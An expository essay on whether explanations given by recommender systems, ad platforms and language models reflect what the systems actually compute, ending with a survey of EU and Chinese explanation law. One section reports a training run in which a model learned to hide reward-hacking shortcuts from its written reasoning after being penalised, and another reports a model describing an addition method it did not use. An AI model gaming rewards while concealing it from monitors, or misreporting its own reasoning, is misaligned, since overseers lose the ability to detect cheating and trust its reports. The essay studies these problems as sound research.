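Suppose the news service replaces its formula with a neural network trained only on clicks, with no data on topics. The service still prints "because you like privacy" under article B, because a separate program has identified B as an article about privacy and found that the reader often opens such articles. Both facts are true, but the network never used B's topic, so the line is now a justification rather than the real reason. A faithful explanation would have to describe what the network did. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters.

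### A useful reason or the real one

People who defend justifications start from the reader's goal. She wants to know whether to open B, and learning that B is about privacy helps her decide. She can check this by glancing at the headline, and it stays true whatever the network did. Similarly, people found the tags on MovieLens useful for judging films, although the recommender hadn't used them.

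The real reason may also be a trade secret or too complex to follow. Guesmi and colleagues cite studies in which too much detail about a system's logic confused people and made them feel they understood the system less.

The other side replies that readers use an explanation for more than the choice in front of them. The line under B helps a reader with that choice, but it may also mislead her into deleting privacy from her profile to get fewer such articles. Nothing will change, because the network never reads the profile.

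In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady expect people to fill gaps in explanations of language models with their own assumptions, which is especially tempting with text because everyone has strong intuitions about language. They consider the dangerous case to be a false explanation that changes the reader's mental model. A sceptical reader learns nothing from it but is no worse off. Even a true explanation can fail if it contradicts a belief the reader would rather keep. They cite an experiment in which heatmaps with random highlighting increased people's trust in a machine's predictions. We therefore can't count on readers to notice that an explanation is false.

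Sevastjanova and El-Assady also want explanations to be complete. Defenders of justification can reasonably reply that nobody would read a complete explanation of a large system, so requiring completeness would forbid nearly every explanation that people do read. But this argument defends only incomplete explanations, not unsound ones.

### Editing a profile to see whether it counts

An input explanation is unfaithful if the system doesn't use the profile it displays. Researchers can test this by editing the profile and checking whether the results change. If a reader of the original news service deleted privacy from their profile and B's score didn't change, the service would have to be using something else. On a real platform, researchers also need a comparison group, because feeds change from day to day even when nobody edits a profile.

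An explanation can be faithful to what a system computes without being accurate about the person. If a page lists golf among the interests of someone who hates golf, it is faithful as long as the system uses that entry to pick her advertisements. Even a perfect description of her is unfaithful if the system ignores it. Asking people whether their profile is right therefore tests only its accuracy.

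In the best-known survey of this kind, published in January 2019, the Pew Research Center directed 963 American Facebook users to the page where Facebook lists the interests and traits it has assigned to them for advertising. 74% hadn't known that the list existed. Most (59%) said the categories described them at least somewhat accurately, while 27% said they were not very or not at all accurate. In 2022, Aafaq Sabir and co-workers created 14 new accounts and judged about a third of the interests Facebook inferred for them to be inaccurate or irrelevant. When they asked 146 users about their own lists, the figure was 29%.

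*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the same page was complete. The researchers wrote a browser extension that saved the page every day for 35 volunteers over five months. The page listed from 4 to 893 attributes per person, with a median of 153. On an average day, about 11 attributes appeared or disappeared, so someone who checked her page once would have missed much of what Facebook had inferred about her.

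The researchers then compared the page with the reasons Facebook gave for individual advertisements. For 24 of the 35 volunteers, these reasons included attributes that had never been on the page, 205 in total. The page also left out everything from data brokers, companies that collect information such as people's income and purchases. Brokers supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes available to advertisers in the United States.

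Facebook explained where each interest came from, but 97% of the 9,929 explanations were too vague to act on. In a typical one, Facebook told the user that they had liked a page related to the interest but didn't name the page. A user who wanted to stop Facebook from drawing the same conclusion again couldn't tell what to avoid.

None of this shows whether editing the list works. Castleman and Korolova (2024) tested that in *Why am I Still Seeing This* with 201 Facebook users, each assigned one advertising topic, either parenting or body weight control. They asked a random half of each group to mark "See less" for their topic. On its help page, Facebook promised that people who did this would get fewer advertisements on the topic, and that advertisers could no longer target them by an interest in it.

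Participants submitted the advertisements in their feeds in three rounds, about a week apart, and marked "See less" at the start of the second round. The researchers scored every advertisement as related to the topic (1), somewhat related (0.5) or unrelated (0). The table shows the average scores as percentages.

| Topic and group | First round | Third round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parenting, no change | 13.0% | 19.1% |
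| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Body weight, no change | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Body weight, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |

The researchers had asked people who saw nothing on their topic to visit related advertisers' websites, which probably explains most of the increases. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant for either topic (p = .229 for parenting and .129 for body weight). Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective.

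That claim is a little stronger than the figures support. The change in the share of advertisements was 8.5 percentage points more favorable for parenting and 5.6 points more favorable for body weight among people who marked "See less" than among those who changed nothing. But only 46 people used this setting for parenting and 28 for body weight, and each submitted about seven advertisements per round, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It does show that people who ask for less of a topic can still expect to see plenty of it, since those who asked for fewer parenting advertisements still saw the equivalent of one in seven.

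Castleman and Korolova suspect that the control stopped working well because Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed how it targets advertisements. In 2022, it introduced Advantage+ audiences, which let an AI system find the audience, so the advertiser no longer has to name an interest such as parenting. The system uses what people have bought and browsed, and how people like them have responded to advertisements. If it doesn't use the list of interests, removing an entry will have little effect. Meta doesn't disclose which advertisements use Advantage+, so the researchers couldn't confirm this.

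### Checking Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

To test an output explanation, researchers need to know the real reason for the result. Andreou and colleagues knew it because they bought the advertisements themselves.

The researchers' extension had already collected 26,173 advertisements, along with the text behind Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button. They then ran 135 small campaigns that suggested holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, aimed at their own volunteers. To make sure the volunteers saw them, they bid more than three times the price Facebook suggested. For the 96 campaigns that reached at least one volunteer, the researchers could compare Facebook's explanation with the settings they had chosen.

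The explanations were systematically incomplete. In 79 campaigns, the researchers required two or three attributes at once, but Facebook never showed more than one. If two attributes were of the same type, it always showed the more common one. For example, when the researchers targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation mentioned video games. If the types differed, Facebook chose demographic attributes first, then interests, then contact lists uploaded by the advertiser, then behaviour.

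The more common attribute is usually the less informative one. Information theory measures how much we learn from a fact in bits:

information = log₂(1 / share of people for whom the fact is true)

If 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have another, the first conveys 0.15 bits of information and the second 6.6. An explanation that shows only the first gives the user almost no information about why the advertiser chose her. It also makes it easy for advertisers to hide their targeting. An advertiser targeting people by a sensitive interest could add a second condition that two billion users meet, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, and Facebook would probably show only that condition.

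Other explanations mentioned conditions that didn't exist. In 65 campaigns, the researchers set no location, but every explanation stated that the advertiser may want to reach people in the user's location. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading rather than incorrect because of the word "may", though few users would read the sentence that carefully.

The volunteers were colleagues and relatives of the researchers, and only 14 of them received the test advertisements. This matters less than it would in a survey, because a single counterexample proves that an explanation can be incomplete. The order of precedence is less certain, because some pairs of types appeared in only one campaign.

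In response to the concern about malicious advertisers, Facebook said it aims to catch them when it reviews advertisements before publication, Quartz reported. According to the same article, people found very exact explanations creepy and would rather read that they were loyal to a brand than see a list of their purchases, but they also wanted explanations to be specific. An explanation can be tactful without hiding a condition, for example by naming the brand and leaving out the purchases. Facebook's review may well stop some abuse, but relying on it means users have to trust the company instead of checking for themselves.

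Facebook has since changed its explanations and its advertising system. Between 2022 and 2024, it removed thousands of the categories that advertisers could target. In 2023, it added a section about the user's activity to the explanations. It generates this section with machine learning models similar to those that help deliver the advertisements.

Castleman and Korolova checked the newer explanations on the 3,868 advertisements from their study. They looked first at local advertisements, such as property listings or events in a particular town, because somebody must have selected the audience by place or by a closely related activity. For 67% of these, the explanation gave only generic conditions, such as being an adult living in the United States. Another 17% mentioned an interest and 16% an activity. A week after the "See less" request, most of the advertisements that people still received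 on their chosen topic also came with generic explanations.

The problem has therefore changed since Andreou and colleagues' campaigns, in which the advertiser chose several conditions and Facebook hid all but one. If an advertiser now leaves the targeting to Advantage+, an AI system makes the choice that matters. Facebook can then accurately list every condition the advertiser set without the user learning why she in particular saw the advertisement.

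Most users couldn't check whether an explanation matches what the system computes. In Guo and Wei's catalogue, 83% of the notices that helped people understand a decision had no history, log or public record to compare them with.

### When a rule fits the results but not the mechanism

A process explanation can also fit the results without describing the system. When designers can't explain a complex model, they often train a simple one to imitate it and explain that instead. They usually report how often the two agree:

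agreement = cases where both models give the same result / all cases tested

The simplified rules and weights for wine and mushrooms, for example, agreed with the neural networks in 90% of cases, but two systems can agree that often and still work in completely different ways.

Suppose another news service puts an article on its front page if enough readers have opened it, and has no data on topics. Of last month's 100 articles, 50 reached the front page, and 45 of these were about privacy. Five of the other 50 were also about privacy. A program that looks for a simple rule will find "articles about privacy go on the front page", which is right for 90 of the 100 articles (45 that reached the front page and 45 that didn't). The rule implies that the service selects articles by topic, which it doesn't.

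A writer who believed this rule would write about privacy, when she actually needs to attract readers. She could have learned this from the ten exceptions, the only articles for which topic and popularity give different predictions. Researchers should therefore test a simplified model on such cases as well as typical ones. If none exist, they can create some, for instance by submitting an article on gardening and getting many people to open it.

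Researchers with access to the system's internals can test an explanation more directly. They can change the part that supposedly produces the result and see whether the result changes as it should if the explanation is correct. Researchers have used this method to check the explanations language models give of their own behavior.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model can give a fluent explanation of any of its answers. But it produces the explanation as it produces all its text, by predicting the next word, and this procedure does not guarantee that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer.

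Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) found a clear example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and traced how it arrived at 95. Two groups of internal steps worked in parallel:

- One path estimated the rough size of the result, somewhere around 92.
- The other path looked only at the last digits. Since 6 + 9 = 15, the result had to end in 5.

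Later steps combined the rough estimate with the last digit. If the estimate narrows the result to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. They found no sign of this procedure in the computation. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by getting sums right during training.

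To trace the paths, the researchers first trained a replacement for parts of the model, which does nearly the same work with units that people can more easily interpret. It is related to the sparse autoencoders that researchers use on recommenders. They then determined what each unit responds to by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some units were active whenever the result was in a certain range, others only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Next, they calculated how strongly each active unit had influenced the others and the final answer, which gave them a wiring diagram for this one sum. Finally, they suppressed groups of units in the original model and checked whether the later steps changed as they had predicted from the diagram.

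The last step makes the diagram more than another plausible story. The diagram is still a simplification, because the replacement doesn't reproduce the model perfectly. The team also reported that the method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The finding concerns one kind of task in one model, so we can't use it to estimate how often such explanations are wrong.

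As a justification, the schoolbook explanation proves that 95 is correct, and a pupil who wants to learn addition needs nothing more. But it would mislead an engineer who wants to know what mistakes the model is likely to make. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, so she would expect wrong answers to be ten too low. If the model's rough estimate is too high, it could just as well answer 105, which forgetting a carry can't produce.

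### When training changes the written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use it to work out the answer. Developers read it, or have another AI system read it, to check whether a model is cheating on its task. They can only detect cheating this way if the reasoning mentions it.

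In October 2026, Google described how training can undermine the match between a model's explanation and what it computes. Google's models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards good solutions. A model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Developers call this reward hacking and try to penalise it. In one training run, the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

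Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

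These figures allow a rough calculation. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and the model mentioned the other 89. If hacking rose at the same rate as the signs of it, there were 126 shortcuts at the end, of which 46 were silent (126 × 0.364) and 80 were mentioned. The number of silent shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only a tenth. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

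Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the decline. But the run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Other developers have made the same mistake with less obvious consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a company's report on such an accident ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning). The company looked for harm to its models' reasoning and concluded there had probably been no substantial effect. According to the review, Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning to grading in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models. An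 accidental penalty evidently doesn't always ruin the reasoning. But reasoning that hides a shortcut looks much like reasoning for a solution without one, so developers have to compare the text with what the model did to tell whether the penalty has ruined it.

### Where a justification is enough

A justification is enough when the reader can check the reason without knowing anything about the system and needs it only to decide something about the result. Someone choosing a film can use the fact that it shares a director with one she loved, and a pupil learning to add can follow the schoolbook method step by step. Researchers can test these explanations without examining the algorithm, by checking whether people chose better films or learned to add.

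A justification is not enough when people want to do something about the system itself, such as correct a profile, predict what the system will show next, find out whether an advertiser singled them out, or check a model for cheating. The users who marked "See less" acted on what Facebook had told them about its targeting, and many kept seeing the same kind of advertisement. In these cases, a false explanation can be worse than none, because people without one know to look elsewhere.

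Many explanations have readers of both kinds, and the company can't tell them apart, but it can word its explanations to claim only what it knows. "This article is about privacy, a topic you often read" describes the article and the reader, so it remains true even if an unreadable network made the selection. Because "We recommended this because you like privacy" makes a claim about the system, a company should print it only if changing that interest would change the recommendation, which the company can test beforehand.

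## Which explanation serves whom, and what the law requires

A reader who comes across article C needs a line or two to decide whether to open it. The journalist who wrote it needs to know why hardly anyone saw it, which a line addressed to readers won't tell her. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles with user studies and noted that no earlier review had worked out how designers adapt explanations to different audiences. The matches in this table are therefore based partly on the decisions each group faces.

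| Group | Typical question | Scope that answers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday users | "Should I open this?" | Output, or input if something looks wrong |
| Students | "Which topics has the tutor marked as weak?" | Input |
| People subject to a decision | "Why did they refuse me, and is my data right?" | Output and input |
| People whose items the system recommends | "Why did so few people see my work?" | Process, across all users |
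| Developers | "What will it get wrong next?" | Process, checked against many outputs |
| Auditors and regulators | "Does it do what the company claims?" | All three, for many users |

### What each group has to decide

Everyday users are the best-studied group, and most of the people interviewed about RIMA found a short reason enough for judging a paper. News readers also want to know how the algorithm shapes their reading as a whole, which no explanation of a single article can show. *Know you algorithm*, an article on news personalisation, argues that media organisations should above all explain the effect on a person's news diet and the role of editorial values in the algorithm, and that explanations of individual decisions are of limited use. The FeedVis study fits this view, since people began to steer their feeds after seeing what Facebook had left out.

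Students need input explanation because they may be poor judges of what they know. An open learner model therefore helps most if it also shows the work it is based on, such as three fraction exercises a student got wrong. She can then tell whether she has a gap in her knowledge or made a typing error. Evidence that students benefit is still limited.

Someone refused a loan has to decide whether to contest the refusal, correct the data or change something and apply again. Suppose a lender rates income, payment record and time at the current address from 0 to 1 and accepts applicants who score at least 0.6:

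score = 0.4 × income + 0.35 × payment record + 0.25 × address

An applicant with the values 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.565. The lender could truthfully give her the counterfactual explanation that an address value of 0.34 would have been enough. But perhaps her payment record is 0.9 only because the lender has wrongly listed one bill as late. With the correct value of 1, she would score exactly 0.6 and get the loan. She can find this mistake only if she also sees her data.

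Developers need to know how a system will behave in cases they haven't tried, so merely plausible reasons are of little use to them. They also have to check explanations against what the system does, as Google's accidental penalty showed. Auditors need the same kind of evidence, plus access to material the company may prefer to withhold, such as the parts missing from X's published code.

### Why few people saw an item

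Musicians, journalists and sellers depend on recommender systems, but most explanations are written for their audiences. Suppose the news service has 10,000 readers and article C, which is mostly about robotics, appears in the top ten for 300 of them. Each of the 300 may see the explanation "because you like robotics". Many of the other 9,700 may also like robotics but have missed C because of its modest popularity. If its popularity rose from 0.5 to 0.9, its score would rise by 0.12 for every reader. An author who saw only the readers' explanation could conclude instead that the 9,700 don't care about robotics.

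Varasteh and Burke (2026), in *Why didn't more people see it?*, developed an explanation for this group, whom they call providers. They measured each item's exposure:

exposure = users with the item in their top ten / all users

For article C, this is 300 / 10,000 = 0.03. They trained three collaborative recommenders on film ratings from MovieLens and music listening data from Last.fm. For each recommender, they then trained a second model to predict every item's exposure from a handful of features, including the item's popularity, how often it appeared in the histories of similar users, and its release year. These models accounted for 83% to 93% of the variation in exposure among items they hadn't seen in training.

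The most important feature depended on the recommender. Popularity mattered most for BPR, a version of matrix factorisation, accounting for 50% of the total importance for films and 70% for music. For a neural recommender applied to the films, how often similar users had watched the item accounted for 80%. On the music data, a single feature explained 60% to 70% of the variation for each recommender.

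This could save a musician from changing the wrong thing. The only features providers could control were the release year and, for music, a track's energy and whether it had vocals, and all three had about zero importance. Varasteh and Burke therefore call their explanations diagnostic. A musician can learn that low exposure needn't reflect a song's quality, but only the platform can change how much popularity counts.

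The high accuracy deserves some caution because four of the features describe the users who received an item, and the researchers set them to zero if nobody did. The second model can therefore recognise an item with no exposure from those zeros. Varasteh and Burke reply that they wanted to describe the pattern of exposure, not predict the effect of changing something, and that popularity, which doesn't have this problem, was the strongest feature for BPR. That reply is fair if the aim is description, but a provider who wants to know what would increase her exposure needs an experiment. The researchers also haven't yet shown these explanations to any providers.

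### Matching the level of detail to the person

People in the same group also differ from each other, and two papers examined whether their personal characteristics predict how much detail they like. *Is More Always Better?* (Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues, 2022) analysed explanations of recommended tweets, and *Explaining User Models with Different Levels of Detail for Transparent Recommendation* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2022) analysed explanations of the user model. Both used RIMA and had 31 participants with the same average age, gender split and average questionnaire time. They almost certainly analysed the same people, whose ratings also supplied the 2021 comparison of input and output explanations, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

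Participants rated themselves on six characteristics: how much they enjoy hard thinking ("need for cognition"), their familiarity with charts, their openness to new technology, their tendency to trust, their knowledge of Twitter, and their knowledge of AI and recommender systems. The researchers then tested whether each characteristic changed the effect of detail on the ratings for each of the seven aims. These are the effects they found:

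| Characteristic | Explanations of recommendations | Explanations of the user model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need for cognition | Satisfaction (p = .033) | Satisfaction (p = .036) |
| Familiarity with charts | Trust (.034) | Transparency (.018), scrutability (.030), trust (.015), effectiveness (.029), efficiency (.044) |
| Openness to new technology | Scrutability (.039), effectiveness (.030), efficiency (.048) | Transparency (.001) |
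| Tendency to trust | None | Scrutability (.014) |
| Knowledge of AI | Efficiency (.047) | None |
| Knowledge of Twitter | None | None |

People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy hard thinking, were more satisfied with the advanced explanation of their user model than with the basic one, while the others preferred the basic one. But for the recommended tweets, people with a high need for cognition were least satisfied with the advanced explanation. Their comments suggest this was because the flow chart was hard to read and used example values, when they had wanted to see their own data.

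Familiarity with charts had a similar effect. People who often work with charts trusted the heatmap for tweets most, while other people's trust rose with each level of detail. Surprisingly, knowledge of AI was linked only to finding the basic and intermediate explanations of the tweets more efficient, so the study does not support a rule such as "show experts the algorithm". All the participants had published research, though, and the result could be different in a more varied group.

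Any of these effects could be due to chance. Six characteristics and seven aims make 42 tests per paper, or 84 in total, so the researchers could expect about four false positives at the 5% threshold. They found 14 significant effects, but none would survive a strict correction for 84 tests. The tests also overlap, because somebody who dislikes an explanation tends to rate it low on several aims. The five effects of familiarity with charts on the ratings of the user-model explanations may therefore reflect one real effect or one chance result. The ratings also measured opinions, so they don't show who understood RIMA better.

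The participants' comments favour letting people choose the amount of detail themselves, which is simpler than tailoring explanations to personality. Twenty-three said this choice was helpful, while five wanted a single explanation. Tailoring would also require a service to build another profile of each person, which it would then have to explain.

### Access to data and the "logic involved"

European law distinguishes between scopes, although it doesn't use the term. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them, including data the company has inferred. The same article adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" for fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The order of stories in a news feed will rarely qualify.

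It was unclear for years how much a company had to reveal about this logic. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the most detailed answer so far in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer (CK in the judgment) a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit.

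A Vienna court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that get the same value. The expert said CK should also receive scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list, but held that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The law requires a concise and intelligible explanation, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. People need to understand a decision before they can contest it, and as the hypothetical lender shows, a formula is of little use to an applicant who doesn't know her own values. The Court suggested that it could be enough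 to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" rule out a mere justification. If the Vienna court finds that the score Dun & Bradstreet sent CK differed from the assessment that led to the refusal, the company must also explain why. A company cannot refuse to give an explanation because its system is too complex. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general exception for trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

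The judgment is more useful to people who want to understand a decision than to those who want to verify the explanation. The expert's list would have let CK, or somebody helping her, recalculate the score. A counterfactual is easier to read but harder to check, and people may mistake the features it names for the most important ones. It may also name something a person can't change. According to the expert, CK's assessment used data such as her date of birth and sex. Learning that a man with otherwise identical data would have got the contract wouldn't help her improve her score, but it would give her a strong reason to complain.

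### The main parameters of a feed

For feeds, the more relevant law is the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms in general since February 2024. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This is a duty to explain the process. If users can choose between several versions of a feed, platforms must let them switch easily within the feed itself. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling.

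Article 27 doesn't require exact weights, so the news service could state that "we rank articles by your interests and by popularity, and your interests count more" and give its reasons. That statement is true of the actual weights of 70% and 30%, which put B first, but it would also be true of 90% and 10%, which would put A first by 0.884 to 0.810. A reader would learn that popularity matters, but she couldn't predict her list.

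The Act requires an output explanation only for some results. Article 26 requires platforms to let users see, directly from an advertisement, the main reasons it was shown to them. No such rule applies to ordinary recommendations. Article 17 requires platforms to give reasons to people whose posts they restrict or demote for being illegal or breaking platform rules. Someone whose post ranks low because few people have opened it gets no explanation under Article 17.

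A separate EU regulation from 2019 required marketplaces and similar services to tell businesses the main parameters behind their rankings. This information comes closer to what providers need, but it describes how the ranking works in general, not what happened to a particular product. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

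The GDPR's right covers decisions without meaningful human involvement, so it may not apply when an employee decides with the help of an AI system. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to fill this gap. It covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, recruitment and lending. According to the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. They can do so only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

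Article 86 mainly creates a duty to explain the output. A rejected job applicant could learn that an AI system ranked her 40th of 50 and that the recruiter interviewed only the top ten. The article doesn't clearly entitle her to learn how the system ranks people in general. It also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A comment from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its practical effect. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations to be good enough for people to challenge decisions.

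The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the right would start to apply. The EU then amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The regulation didn't postpone Article 86, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The right depends on that classification, so it is hard to claim until those rules apply.

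Under another amended provision, the Act will apply to companies using high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers every high-risk system in use today. Someone rejected with the help of one would have no right under Article 86 before December 2027, and perhaps not even then without such a change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. A court could read the provisions more generously, but the GDPR is the safer basis for anyone who needs an explanation now, if it applies to them.

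### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's regulation of recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, covers all three scopes. Companies must publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their algorithms. They must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and select or delete the personal tags that the recommendations use. If an algorithm has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, the company must explain it.

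The Chinese rule about tags is more specific than anything in the Digital Services Act. A European can ask to see her data and have mistakes corrected, but Article 27 doesn't oblige a platform to give her a list of interests to edit. The Chinese rule would serve everyday users well if the tags are what the algorithm really uses. If they aren't, editing them may achieve little, as happened with Facebook's "See less" control.

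China also requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Companies submit an assessment of their own algorithm and the regulator publishes a short description, so the authorities can learn much more than the public. The first public list, published in August 2022, contained 30 algorithms. The regulation also requires companies to promote "mainstream values", so explanation here serves state control of what people see as well as users' rights.

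### Enforcement

CK's case shows how slowly an individual right can work. It concerned a phone contract for €10 a month, which few people would pursue for so long. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and the decision became final. Vienna's city authorities then refused to enforce it because they considered the company's earlier information sufficient. CK went to court to have it enforced. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the first judgment, and the case still had to go back to Vienna.

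In June 2025 the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to make commitments by the online marketplace AliExpress legally binding. Some of these commitments cover the transparency of its recommendations and advertising. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. The fine was for the design of the paid checkmark, faults in X's public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data, not for a poor explanation of the feed. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to include the company's move to a recommender based on Grok.

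Private organisations can also go to court. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 a Dutch court ordered the company to let Facebook and Instagram users choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice in place. The order gave users more control over their feeds but didn't require Meta to explain the feeds better.

China's regulators tend to use campaigns. In one, from November 2024 to February 2025, they had platforms review their algorithms for problems such as feeds that narrow what people see and prices that differ between customers.

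The European Union's 2026 amendment expands regulators' powers by letting the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to explain their AI systems and give it access to them, including systems built into the largest platforms. A company that obstructs an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

### Who gets a usable explanation

The law gives the best protection to people subject to automated decisions. They can see their data and demand an explanation of what the system did, and the refused loan applicant needed both. The main weakness of this protection is enforcement. Students benefit from the same rights because a learner model is personal data, but a copy of the data won't necessarily show which answers led to each estimate.

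Everyday users have a right to an explanation of the process, but the law puts it in the terms and conditions, which they will seldom read. When people make a choice, they look at the item in front of them. Platforms are free to add a good reason there, but Guo and Wei's catalogue showed that they rarely do. Extending Article 26 from advertisements to recommendations would better match how people use a feed, provided that the rule required the reason to be true.

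Auditors and regulators are in a much stronger position because they can demand code, data and answers from engineers. Their work helps the other groups only if they publish their findings in a readable form. Developers can usually examine their own systems without needing a legal right, but companies that buy an AI system can't. The AI Act will require sellers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that help buyers interpret the results, but this rule has been postponed to December 2027.

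Providers get the least explanation. They can read the main parameters and, if the platform penalizes them, learn why. None of these duties entitles a musician to know what share of listeners had her song in their recommendations, or whether its popularity or her choice of genre held it back. The platform has the data to calculate both, and it could share the results without revealing anything about any individual listener, because they cover all listeners together.
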